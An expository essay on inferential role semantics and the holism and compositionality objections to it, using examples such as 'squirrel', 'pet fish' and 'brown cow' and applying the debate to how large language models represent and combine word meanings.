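# Holism and compositionality objections to inferential role semantics, applied to language models

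## Inferential role, holism and what a language model is

Inferential role semantics is a theory in the philosophy of language and mind on which a word means what it does because of the inferences it takes part in. These inferences link the word to the grounds on which speakers apply it and the conclusions they draw once someone has applied it. Together they make up the word's inferential role, which many authors call its conceptual role. The theory descends from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first to build a systematic account around inference. The main rival theories start with reference, the relation between a word and the things it applies to.

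Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore became the theory's best-known critics. From the early 1990s they argued that meanings of this kind would be holistic, each depending on all the others. As a result, they argued, meanings would shift with every change of belief, no two speakers would share them, and they would not combine into the meanings of phrases. Their debate concerned people, but since 2022 several philosophers and cognitive scientists have applied the theory to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the same objections arise there. Models differ usefully from human speakers in that an engineer can copy a model, change the copy, and compare the two number by number.

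### The inferential role of "squirrel"

A pattern from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, where the examples are "brother" and "vixen", carries over to "squirrel". Some inferences lead to the word:

- "x is the offspring of two squirrels" → "x is a squirrel"
- "x is a small, bushy-tailed rodent that lives in trees and eats nuts" → "x is a squirrel"

Others lead away from it:

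- "x is a squirrel" → "x is an animal"
- "x is a squirrel" → "x has parents"
- "x is a squirrel" → "x is not a building"
- "x is a squirrel" → "x buries nuts in autumn"
- "x is a squirrel" → "x will empty the bird feeder"

On this theory, understanding "squirrel" means being ready to make inferences like these. The list of inferences has no natural end. That a squirrel is an animal seems to be part of the word's meaning, while the bird feeder example seems to be something we learn about squirrels. Much of the dispute over holism is about whether this apparent difference is real.

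Defenders of inferential role semantics disagree about which inferences determine meaning. Naturalists count the inferences a speaker makes or would make. Normativists, most prominently Robert Brandom, count those a speaker ought to make. Ned Block, a naturalist, includes the effects a thought would have as well as those it does have, and extends the idea to the role of a symbol inside a computer or a brain (*Semantics, Conceptual Role*, 1997). Hartry Field, another naturalist, replaced rules with probabilities. He defined the role of a thought A as the values of P(A | B), the probability the thinker would give to A on the supposition of B, for every other thought B. A wider form of the theory adds links to perception and action, such as the sight of a squirrel prompting the word. A model trained on text alone has no such links, so the narrower form, with its word-to-word inferences, fits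 it most easily.

One reason to think that meaning works like this is that reference seems too coarse. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" apply to the same stuff, yet a person who knows both expressions can accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. The two expressions differ in the inferences that person draws with them. Another reason is that having a concept seems to take more than responding reliably to something, since a thermostat responds reliably to temperature and understands nothing. Someone who has the concept *red* also knows that what is red has a colour and is not blue.

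### Atomism, molecularism and holism

According to atomism, each word has its meaning independently of every other word in the language. Atomists usually explain meaning by a causal or informational link between a word and a kind of thing, so that "dog" means dog because dogs cause people to say "dog". Fodor and Lepore pointed out that if atomism is right, a language could have a word that means what "dog" means in English even if it had no other words.

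Molecularism is the view that a word's meaning depends on a small set of other words. Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, offers the example of "chase", which a molecularist might explain as "try to catch". "And" is a simpler example. Two rules seem to give its whole meaning. The first lets you infer both p and q from "p and q", and the second lets you infer "p and q" from p together with q. Speakers with very different opinions can all follow these rules, and so can all mean the same thing by "and".

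Meaning holism is the view that all the meanings in a language depend on one another. Authors define it slightly differently. For Block, a holist believes that a sentence's place in a whole web of sentences fixes its meaning. *Meaning Holism* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more demanding definition, on which a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest.

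One attraction of holism, according to Block, is that it fits the way people learn physics. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because these terms can't be defined in words the students already understand.

### From role to holism

The best-known argument for holism starts from inferential role. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, a paper of 1991, set it out in roughly this form:

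1. Some of the inferences a word takes part in belong to its meaning.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that belong to its meaning from those that do not.
3. So all the inferences a word takes part in belong to its meaning.

Anyone who accepts inferential role semantics accepts premise 1. Premise 2 comes from W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which attacks the distinction between analytic truths, which hold in virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. "Bachelors are unmarried" is the stock example of an analytic truth, while "bachelors dislike commitment" would be synthetic. Quine examined the available explanations of "analytic", which appealed to definition, the substitution of synonyms, or the stipulated rules of an artificial language, and found that each relied on some notion that needed explaining just as much. He also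 held that we never test a statement against experience on its own. When a prediction fails, a scientist can in principle give up any of the many assumptions behind it, so no statement has its own body of evidence that could serve as its meaning.

If no principle separates "is an animal" from "will empty the bird feeder", both belong on the squirrel list. The words in these entries have lists of their own. In a chain from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". Since the squirrel list also includes "is not a building", "is not a number" and so on, the connections soon reach every word in the language.

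The atomist rejects premise 1 and holds that no inference is part of a word's meaning, however useful it may be to someone who has the word. The molecularist accepts that some inferences are part of a word's meaning but rejects premise 2, and so must explain which ones are. That explanation seems to require the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore think no one can give such an explanation, and Fodor adopts atomism. Over the past few decades philosophers have become more hopeful about a workable version of the distinction, though it remains disputed.

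Fodor and Lepore call the argument a slippery slope even as they present it, and Block calls it fallacious. No principled number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, some inferences might clearly belong to the meaning of "squirrel" and others clearly not, with unclear cases in between. Block adds that the argument is still "onto something", because a molecularist needs some way to pick out the inferences that matter, and vagueness does not provide one.

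A further gap, which matters more for what follows, is that even if every inference helps to fix a word's meaning, changing one belief need not change that meaning. Let D be everything that fixes the meaning, M the meaning itself, and f the function from D to M, so that M = f(D). A change in a single belief changes D. But every change in D changes M only if f is one-to-one, which means that different inputs never give the same output. Many functions are not one-to-one. For example, every answer in an exam counts towards whether a candidate passes, but changing one answer usually leaves the result the same. So the demanding kind of holism needs an extra premise about f. Theorists who identify a word's meaning with its total role supply that premise, since f then returns its input unchanged, but those who say only that the role fixes the meaning do not.

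Fodor and Lepore thought the conclusion absurd because it seems to rule out two people ever sharing a belief. They offered this absurdity, along with the problem of compositionality, as a reason to give up inferential role semantics.

### How a language model works

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text through a long chain of simple arithmetical steps. The first step splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method of creating tokens starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, so a frequent word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

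The model then looks up an embedding for each token: a list of numbers, or vector, often thousands of numbers long. At this stage "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every vector in the light of the others. The part of a layer that does this is attention. From each token's current vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three further vectors. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j (a single number, larger when the two vectors point the same way), divides by √d, where d is the length of the keys, and converts the results into positive shares that sum to 1:

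a(i, j) = softmax( q(i) · k(j) / √d )

The update for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share a(i, j). In "the squirrel hid the nut because it was hungry", attention can carry information from "squirrel" to the vector for "it" by giving "squirrel" a large share. A layer runs many such calculations side by side, then transforms each vector separately and passes the results on. The pattern of numbers the network produces along the way is its activation for that input.

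The model uses the output of its last layer to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "the squirrel buried the", a good model gives "nut" or "acorn" a high probability and "cathedral" a very low one. The model generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again.

All the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in those multiplications. A large model has billions of them, and they start random. During training the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of instructions with good answers.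 Developers of chatbots also collect people's rankings of alternative replies, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use its scores to adjust the first. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the activations vary with the input.

Nobody in this process writes down that squirrels are animals or records it separately from the fact that squirrels raid bird feeders. The same procedure adjusts the same weights for both. If a trained model contains a division between meaning and belief, it arose during training without anyone designing it.

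### Three candidates for a word's role

The closest parallel to a human speaker's inferential role is the set of inferences a model draws in its outputs. An experimenter can give a model the premise that Rover is a squirrel, ask whether Rover is an animal, and repeat this for thousands of premises and conclusions. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's normative version of the theory suits language models, and they look to the human rankings used in training as a source of norms. They concede that the theory does not fit easily with a network that processes information below the level of symbols. A language model's conditional probabilities resemble Field's, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, and a popular falsehood can be very likely to come next.

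Some critics doubt that inferences in a model's output are enough to give it meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's inputs and outputs conform to the two rules for "and", but still denies that the outputs mean anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more tentatively calls it unclear whether conceptual role semantics applies to models, because their inferential patterns do not resemble the processing that the theory describes.

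A different candidate is the word's distribution in text. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with a toy table of how often some words occur near others:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine of the angle between two rows is a standard measure of similarity, equal to 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings have similar distributions, so similar rows are evidence of similar meanings. According to a distributional theory of meaning, a word's distribution also determines its meaning. This leads to holism without Quine's arguments,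 because a full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary. A molecularist would need a reason to exclude most of the columns.

Grindrod and colleagues hold that today's models remain distributional at their core, since attention only modifies vectors that already encode distributions. Arai and Tsugawa think distributional semantics is too limited to explain these models, though they allow that one could read their own proposal as an extension of it. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, prefers inferential role to reference but goes further than Brandom, who treats the sentence as the basic unit of meaning, a view Havlík counts as molecularism. Havlík argues that to understand the sentences that give a word its meaning, a speaker must understand their other words, which depend on further sentences, and so on, and concludes that a text corpus as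 a whole grounds the meanings of its parts.

The remaining candidate is the set of relations between a word's representation and the other representations inside the network. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend this one in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be microscopic or exist only online, so what counts as one depends on the concept's relations to others, such as payment, letter and delivery, rather than on any list of physical features. They welcome the holism this implies, pointing out that when credit cards changed what "payment" covers, the meaning of "postage stamp" changed too, and people saw at once that they could buy stamps by card. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role.

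These candidates for a word's inferential role can give different results. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights have been exposed to the same distributions, so if distribution determines role, "squirrel" has the same role in both, even if their internal states are related differently. Piantadosi and Hill say that training data cannot settle what a system means, because the data may not reveal how its internal states relate to one another. Measuring those relations is also difficult, because a transformer, the type of network described above, gives "squirrel" a different vector in each sentence and at each layer, and researchers have to choose which vectors to compare. Fine-tuning also complicates the distributional view, since a chatbot that has learned from human rankings no longer tracks the distribution of words in its original training text.

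None of these proposals is generally accepted. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The link with holism is now standard enough to appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia, whose entry, as revised in October 2026, includes theories that explain an expression's meaning by its distribution in a corpus among the routes to meaning holism. The entry associates this approach chiefly with language models.

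If that is right, the objections to holism also bear on language models, and experiments can address some of them. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a few new facts, do the roles of all its words change, including "squirrel", or only the roles of words closely related to those facts? Can a word have the same role in two separately trained models, or only similar roles? Can anyone measure that similarity without first assuming that some words mean the same in both models? Does the role of a phrase follow from the roles of its words? The answers may differ depending on whether one looks at a model's inferences, its training text, or its internal vectors.

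## Two speakers who differ over one belief: the instability objection

Ruth and Omar speak English and have judged the same 1,000 sentences. Ruth accepts them all, and Omar accepts all but "Dogs see in black and white", because he has read, correctly, that dogs can tell blue from yellow. We would naturally say that they mean the same thing by "dog" and that Ruth has a false belief about dogs. But if holism is true, this one difference in belief may leave them with no meanings in common. This is the instability objection, which Grindrod and colleagues call arguably the most pressing one for holists.

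### How one difference reaches every word

Suppose that a word's meaning is its whole inferential role. For simplicity, let the role be the list of sentences containing the word that a speaker accepts, and ignore small words such as "in" and "are". Ruth accepts "Dogs see in black and white" and Omar does not, so the sentence is on her lists for "dog", "see", "black" and "white" but not on his. They therefore mean different things by all four words. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, presents the argument with a different example. If one speaker infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and another does not, they mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous".

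So far the difference affects four words. It spreads because the lists consist of sentences, and a sentence changes its meaning when one of its words does. Ruth and Omar both accept the following:

- "Dogs are animals." They already differ over "dog", so this sentence means different things to them. It is on their lists for "animal", so they now differ over "animal".
- "Squirrels are animals." They differ over "animal", so they differ over "squirrel".
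- "Squirrels eat nuts." Now they differ over "eat" and "nut".
- "People eat bread." Now they differ over "people" and "bread".

In a diagram with a dot for each word and a line between any two words that occur together in an accepted sentence, the difference reaches every word connected to "dog", however indirectly. A small group of words that never occurred with the others would be unaffected, but ordinary vocabulary has few such groups. If every word is connected to every other, any change in the language changes all of it. The philosopher Peter Pagin calls this the total change thesis. If the thesis is true, Ruth and Omar do not share the meaning of a single word, even though they agree on 999 sentences out of 1,000.

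The objection relies on two assumptions, which Kawczyński (2017) separates in *Is Meaning Holism Compatible with Semantic Minimalism?* The first is that a speaker's beliefs determine what the speaker's words mean, so the disagreement about dogs produces a difference in meaning. The second is that meanings depend on each other, so that difference spreads to the meanings of other words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*, the interdependence of meanings does not by itself make them unstable. But a holist can't simply deny that meaning depends on use, because the usual arguments for holism rely on that connection.

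### What Ruth and Omar can no longer do

Suppose Ruth phones Omar to say that his dog is in her garden. Omar seems to understand her only if he takes her words to mean what she means by them, and Grindrod and colleagues treat this as a plausible condition of successful communication. Under the total change thesis, he could meet this condition only if he and Ruth agreed about everything. But then he would already believe that his dog was in her garden, and the call would tell him nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this problem to Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) and Fodor and Lepore's *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992).

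If holism is true, Ruth and Omar also can't disagree about dogs. To disagree, they would need a single claim that she accepts and he rejects. But the claim she accepts uses "dog", "see", "black" and "white" in her senses, and the claim he rejects uses them in his, so they are different claims. They can't agree either, since what Ruth accepts when she accepts "Dogs are animals" is not what Omar accepts.

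Suppose Ruth now reads the article that Omar read and changes her mind. On the holist's account, her new attitude to the sentence changes the roles of its words, so there is no claim that she used to believe and now rejects. In *Holism*, Block (1998) gives the example of someone who accepts and later rejects "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon", and asks how, on this account, anyone could reason about which of their beliefs to give up.

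For the holist, even drawing a new conclusion can change what a word means. Before she read the article, Ruth might have reasoned that dogs see in black and white, that nothing that sees in black and white can tell a blue ball from an equally bright yellow one, and therefore that dogs can't tell those balls apart. If the conclusion was new to her, accepting it would add a sentence to her list for "dog". "Dog" would then mean one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion, so the argument would equivocate, like one that uses "bank" for a river bank in the premise and a savings bank in the conclusion. If she repeated the steps afterwards, the argument would be valid, but she would already believe its conclusion. The Encyclopedia's notes draw a partial reply from Brandom. If a speaker counts as already believing whatever follows from their explicit beliefs, a valid inference doesn't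 change the meanings, though a mistaken one still does.

Michael Dummett, the main defender of molecularism, raised an objection from language learning. If the meaning of each word depends on all the others, it seems a child can't master any part of English before mastering the whole. A holist can answer that the child speaks a series of small languages, each complete in itself. But then the child and its parents never speak the same language, and the holist must again explain how they communicate.

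The remaining consequence concerns psychology. We explain a great deal with generalisations such as "People who are thirsty and believe that there is a glass of water in front of them will, other things being equal, try to drink it." Fodor and Lepore's example is that believing one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenaline. Laws like these require many people to share a belief. If Ruth's and Omar's beliefs about the glass never have the same content, there is no shared belief for the law to describe.

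Block's answer to this is probably the best a holist can give without softening the doctrine. He argues that some laws cover contents without naming any. One such law is that, for any action a and goal g, someone who wants g and believes that a is necessary for g will try to do a. This law can apply to Ruth and Omar even if they never have the same goal. Block also compares Fodor and Lepore's example to "Large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below", which is true but which no physicist would call a law. He admits that his own example of a law is trivial, and that any particular holistic state will be rare and short-lived.

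Apart from these arguments, the conclusion is very hard to believe. Someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo does not seem to change what they mean by "elephant". This intuition doesn't settle the question, but a holist who rejects it needs to offer something substantial in return.

### Determinants and meanings

The instability objection also assumes that the function f, from what fixes a meaning to the meaning itself, is one-to-one. Henry Jackman rejects this premise in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (1999), calling holists who accept it radical and those who deny it moderate. Both hold that all of a speaker's beliefs help determine what each word means, but moderate holists add that many different sets of beliefs can yield the same meaning. Jackman complains that holists have taken instability for granted as often as their critics have.

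His main example is a theory in the style of Donald Davidson. Let the meaning of "dog" be the set of things it refers to, and let it refer to whatever makes the most of a speaker's "dog" sentences true. Here is a small version, with three candidates and the six "dog" sentences that Ruth accepts:

| Sentence | If "dog" refers to dogs | If it refers to cats | If it refers to horses |
|---|---|---|---|
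| "Dogs bark" | true | false | false |
| "Puppies grow into dogs" | true | false | false |
| "Dogs descend from wolves" | true | false | false |
| "Dogs eat meat" | true | true | false |
| "Dogs have four legs" | true | true | true |
| "Dogs see in black and white" | false | false | false |

Ruth's scores are five for dogs, two for cats and one for horses. Omar accepts the first five sentences and the denial of the last. That denial is true of all three animals, so his scores are six, three and two. Dogs score highest for both speakers, so Ruth and Omar mean the same by "dog". Dogs would still score highest if Ruth changed her mind about any one sentence. If she came to reject both "Dogs bark" and "Puppies grow into dogs", cats would score four and dogs three. So all the sentences count, although no single one decides the result.

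Jackman's own version also weights beliefs by how entrenched they are, and it assigns referents to all of a speaker's words together, whereas the table holds "wolves" and "meat" fixed. The weighting helps with a standard objection. Someone who regularly calls salamanders "lizards" would have more true beliefs if "lizard" also covered salamanders, but it doesn't. Jackman replies that this speaker has two firmer beliefs, that all lizards are reptiles and that zoologists mean the same thing by "lizard". Counting salamanders as lizards would make those beliefs false.

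If this works, it removes the instability objection to holism as such, and I think it does work to that extent.

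## Pet fish: the objection that inferential roles do not compose

Fodor and Lepore thought a determined holist could accept instability, so their 1991 paper relies on a different objection. Phrases and sentences get their meanings from the meanings of their parts, as "pet fish" does from "pet" and "fish". Fodor and Lepore argued that inferential roles do not combine in this way, and that meanings therefore cannot be inferential roles.

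### Why meanings should combine

According to the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts, together with its grammatical structure, fix the meaning of the whole. For "pet fish":

M(pet fish) = g(M(pet), M(fish))

Here M gives the meaning of an expression, and g is the rule for joining a modifier to a noun. Idioms are exceptions, since nobody could work out what "kick the bucket" means from "kick" and "bucket".

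Fodor and Lepore call compositionality non-negotiable because it explains why language is productive and systematic. Language is productive in that people can understand phrases they have never met. Someone who knows 500 adjectives and 1,000 nouns can form 500,000 combinations, which nobody learns one by one. Language is systematic in that one that can express the thought that Mary loves John can also express the thought that John loves Mary. If the meaning of a sentence comes from its words and their arrangement, we should expect both features. A speaker who knows what "Mary", "loves" and "John" mean, and how English sentences work, has everything needed to understand both sentences.

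### "Weighs less than three ounces"

The table shows which conclusions a typical speaker would draw from each expression. The last row is the example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain the objection.

| Conclusion | From "x is a pet" | From "x is a fish" | From "x is a pet fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x has an owner | yes | no | yes |
| x is not a wild animal | yes | no | yes |
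| x has gills | no | yes | yes |
| x lives in water | no | yes | yes |
| x weighs less than three ounces | no | no | yes |

"Pet fish" inherits the first four conclusions from its parts. It can't inherit the last one, because pet dogs and cod weigh more than three ounces. Speakers draw that conclusion because they know that people mostly keep goldfish and other small fish.

A cleverer rule for combining the lists would not help. Suppose Ruth and Omar have the same list for "pet" and the same list for "fish", but only Ruth expects pet fish to be light, because Omar grew up beside a pond of large koi. Their lists for "pet fish" then differ. A function can't give two outputs for the same inputs, so no rule g can produce both of their lists for "pet fish" from their lists for "pet" and "fish".

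Fodor and Lepore illustrated this objection with "brown cow". Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow". They used "pet fish" in a related argument against the theory that meanings are prototypes, or typical examples. The typical pet fish is small and golden and lives in a bowl, unlike the typical pet or the typical fish.

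Hartry Field's version of the theory, which uses probabilities in place of inferences, seems to face the same difficulty. In Fodor and Lepore's case, with invented numbers, a speaker believes that there are 1,000 cows, 1,000 brown things, and ten things that are both. She also believes that nine of the cows and nine of the brown things are dangerous.

- If the nine dangerous cows are brown, they are also the nine dangerous brown things, and P(dangerous | brown cow) is 0.9.
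- If the dangerous cows are all white and the dangerous brown things are all bears, P(dangerous | brown cow) is 0.

In both cases P(dangerous | cow) and P(dangerous | brown) are 0.009. Those two probabilities therefore do not settle the probability for brown cows.

### Counting only the inferences that combine

A defender of inferential role semantics might count only the inferences that a phrase inherits from its parts. "Has gills" would then belong to the meaning of "pet fish", and "weighs less than three ounces" would be something people know about pet fish. Fodor and Lepore expect this reply and argue that it brings back the analytic/synthetic distinction, because the inferences that count would be the analytic ones, which hold in virtue of meaning. The reply also makes the theory circular, since it explains meaning by inferences that are themselves defined in terms of meaning.

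They conclude that nobody can consistently hold all three of these views: that meanings are inferential roles, that meanings compose, and that the analytic/synthetic distinction is unprincipled. This also undermines the usual argument from inferential roles to holism. That argument requires the distinction to be unprincipled, but in that case compositionality implies that inferences are not part of meaning at all, so the argument still fails.

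Compositionality provides a few analytic inferences. Anyone who thinks that "fish" contributes its meaning to "pet fish" must allow the inference from "pet fish" to "fish". But this doesn't help to decide whether the inference from "fish" to "has gills" is part of the meaning of "fish", and a defender of inferential role semantics needs a principle for that.

Block points out that even a respectable analytic/synthetic distinction might not be enough. The traditional analytic truths about cats include "Cats are animals" and "Cats are grown-up kittens", and those about dogs include "Dogs are animals" and "Dogs are grown-up puppies". The two sets differ only in the words themselves, so a theory that used only analytic inferences could not distinguish "cat" from "dog".

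### Putting the fish into "pet"

Block replies by adding the entry "x weighs less than three ounces if x is a fish" to the list for "pet". Anyone who accepts "x is a pet fish" can infer that x is a pet and that x is a fish, and can then use the new entry to infer that x weighs less than three ounces. Omar, who has koi, lacks this entry. He and Ruth therefore no longer have the same list for "pet", so the argument that no rule could serve both of them fails.

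Block constructs the role of a word from the roles of the sentences that contain it. He does not think of this as a special adjustment, because inferences hold in the first instance between sentences. He gives each sentence a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it. The value of a word is the collection of pairs for all the sentences containing it. To get the value of "Water floats ships" from the value of "water", one searches the collection for that sentence's pair.

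He deals with the probabilities in the same way. On Field's theory, the role of "This cow is dangerous" includes the sentence's probability given every other sentence. Its probability given "This is brown" is 0.9 in the first case above and 0 in the second, so the roles of the parts do differ.

As a result, "pet" carries information about the weight of pet fish, the temper of pet snakes and the habits of pet parrots. Block calls this hyper-compositionality and accepts this consequence. He argues that anyone who rejects it because it puts too much information into "pet" is simply rejecting holism, and that the compositionality objection is therefore not an independent argument against it.

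A more serious problem is explaining how people understand new phrases. With 1,000 nouns, "pet" needs up to 1,000 conditional entries, one for each noun it can modify. If knowing the meaning of "pet" includes already having the entry for newts, that knowledge can't explain how somebody understands "pet newt" on first hearing it. Block distinguishes semantic compositionality, which requires only that a function from parts to wholes exist, from psychosemantic compositionality, which concerns how people represent word meanings and use them to build sentence meanings. He says that only psychosemantic compositionality can explain productivity and systematicity, and that a holistic theory needs a further psychological theory to supply it. He adds, fairly, that other semantic theories need one too. But Fodor and Lepore insisted on compositionality because of productivity and systematicity, and Block's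 function doesn't explain them.

The reply also changes the direction of explanation. Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, points out that "brown" now gets part of its meaning from "brown cow", so meaning no longer passes only from simple expressions to complex ones. He denies that this is compositionality in the traditional sense. In a later reply to Brandom, Fodor and Lepore defend the traditional direction. They allow that translators, and perhaps children, start with whole sentences and work back to the words, but argue that this doesn't make the meanings of words depend on the meanings of sentences, because the order of discovery can differ from the order of dependence.

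How much this matters depends on what compositionality is meant to explain. The philosopher McCullagh notes that Fodor and Lepore require the meanings of phrases to come from the meanings of single words. A weaker requirement is that they come from some finite stock, which could include the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" as a separate item. A finite speaker could learn such a stock by learning "pet", "fish", a general rule for combining words, and the extra fact that pet fish are small. This seems close to what people do, though it means that the role of "pet fish" does not come from its words alone.

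Fodor and Lepore also object to Block's proposal that if every inference involving a word belongs to its meaning, every inference is analytic, an idea they call "perfectly mad". Block replies that they offer little argument for this verdict. He adds that they cannot rely on Quine's view that analyticity is a confusion, since they accept that the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is analytic. Block holds that inferential roles give only narrow meaning, the part of meaning that depends on what is in the speaker's head. Truth belongs to wide meaning, which includes reference. Because narrow meanings are not true or false, nothing is true in virtue of them, and Ruth can have "light" in her narrow meaning of "pet fish" and still be wrong to think that pet fish are light. This answers the objection, but only by making truth depend on reference, the notion that rival theories start from.

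### Brandom: recursive without being compositional

Brandom gives up compositionality but keeps a weaker property, recursiveness, in which the meanings of sentences at each level of complexity depend on those at the level below. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds that the meanings of simple sentences together determine the meanings of the compounds built from them, but working out the meaning of one compound may require looking at many simple sentences that are not parts of it.

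In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom explains the meaning of a sentence by what it rules out. The following simplified example ignores combinations of sentences. Ruth and Omar have four sentences about an animal named Bubbles. Omar uses "shark" for any animal that bites, including dogs.

| Sentence | Ruth: rules out | Omar: rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "Bubbles is a fish" | dog | dog |
| "Bubbles is a goldfish" | dog, shark | dog, shark |
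| "Bubbles is a shark" | dog, goldfish | goldfish |
| "Bubbles is a dog" | fish, goldfish, shark | fish, goldfish |

One sentence entails another if it rules out everything the other rules out. "Bubbles is not a fish" rules out every sentence that entails "Bubbles is a fish". Since "Bubbles is a fish" rules out only "dog", the sentences that entail it are those that rule out "dog". For Ruth these are the sentences with "fish", "goldfish" and "shark", and for Omar only those with "fish" and "goldfish". So "Bubbles is a fish" means the same for both of them but its negation does not, which violates compositionality. Yet anyone with Ruth's whole column can work out what the negation means for her, and can then do the same for more complex sentences.

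This explains how a finite speaker could understand endlessly many sentences in principle, which is all Brandom claims, since he sets aside questions of psychology. A person who had to check her entire vocabulary to understand "not a fish" would be slow, and a compositional language might well be easier to learn. But Fodor and Lepore claimed that language must be compositional, and Brandom's semantics is a counterexample if it works. It doesn't yet account for "pet fish". The "not a fish" example deals with "not", which applies to a whole sentence, and a recursive theory would still need some way to get "weighs less than three ounces" from the simple sentences.

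### What a meaning is and what fixes it

Jackman's own solution relies on the distinction he used against the instability objection, between what determines a word's meaning and the meaning itself. He says that Fodor and Lepore move between two claims, that a word's role *fixes* its meaning and that its role *is* its meaning, and that the compositionality objection refutes only the second. In terms he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, descriptive semantics has to be compositional, because it states what the expressions of a language mean and how their meanings combine. Foundational semantics explains why the expressions have those meanings, and it does not have to be compositional.

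In the Davidsonian theory, "pet" means the set of pets and "fish" the set of fish. If the pets are Rex the dog and Bubbles the goldfish, and the fish are Bubbles and a wild tuna, then "pet fish" means the overlap, which contains only Bubbles. Her weight is not part of the meaning. Ruth and Omar disagree about how much pet fish usually weigh, but their words stand for the same sets, so they mean the same thing by "pet fish". All their beliefs still help determine which sets the words stand for. Simple overlap doesn't work for every phrase, since a decoy duck is not a duck, but Fodor and Lepore face that problem too.

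Jackman also applies the objection to Fodor's own theory, which explains the meaning of "cow" by a causal link between cows and the concept. Causal links don't compose either, since a thinker's link to brown cows is not a combination of the thinker's links to brown things and to cows. Nobody takes this to refute Fodor's theory, because the links only explain how the concepts get their meanings. Jackman acknowledges that Peter Pagin had already argued in 1997 that this kind of holism is compatible with compositionality.

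This seems to me the best reply, but it abandons the strict version of inferential role semantics, on which an expression's meaning is its inferential role. It also brings back the problem that "table salt" and "sodium chloride" would have the same meaning, because they stand for the same set of things.

Jackman's reply has an advantage over Block's and Brandom's. Truth-conditional semantics explains the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it would be true, and usually treats the meaning of "dog" as tied to the set of dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jason Stanley complains that this approach has produced far more results than any attempt to build a semantics from inferences. Jackman can use all of those results, while a holist who identifies meanings with roles has to reproduce them.

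### "Pet fish" in a transformer

In a language model, the calculation that leads from "pet" and "fish" to a representation of the phrase is open to inspection. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the embedding of "pet" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "fish" is (0, 1). In a model that predicts the next token, each token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. Attention can therefore carry information from "pet" to "fish" but not the other way. Suppose that it adds the whole of the vector for "pet", so that the vector at "fish" becomes (1, 1). The layer then transforms each vector separately. Let one unit in this step take a vector (x, y) and output

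max(0, x + y − 1)

The output is 0 for "pet" alone, 0 for "fish" alone and 1 for "pet fish". If later weights use this output to raise the probability of words such as "small" and "bowl", the model will treat pet fish as small. That information is in the weights that combine the two words and in neither embedding, whereas Block put it into the word "pet".

A real model has thousands of numbers in each vector and no unit as tidy as this one, but the principle is the same. The final vector depends on the embeddings, their order, the rest of the text and the weights. The weights resemble the general rule g in being the same for every phrase. But unlike a rule such as "take the overlap of the two sets", they also hold much of what the model has learned about the world.

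Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) note in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that the usual definition of compositionality requires only some function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, and places no limits on the function. The transformer meets this definition, at least if the surrounding text counts as one of the inputs. Otherwise it fails, because the vector at "fish" differs between "Her pet fish died" and "They run a pet fish clinic".

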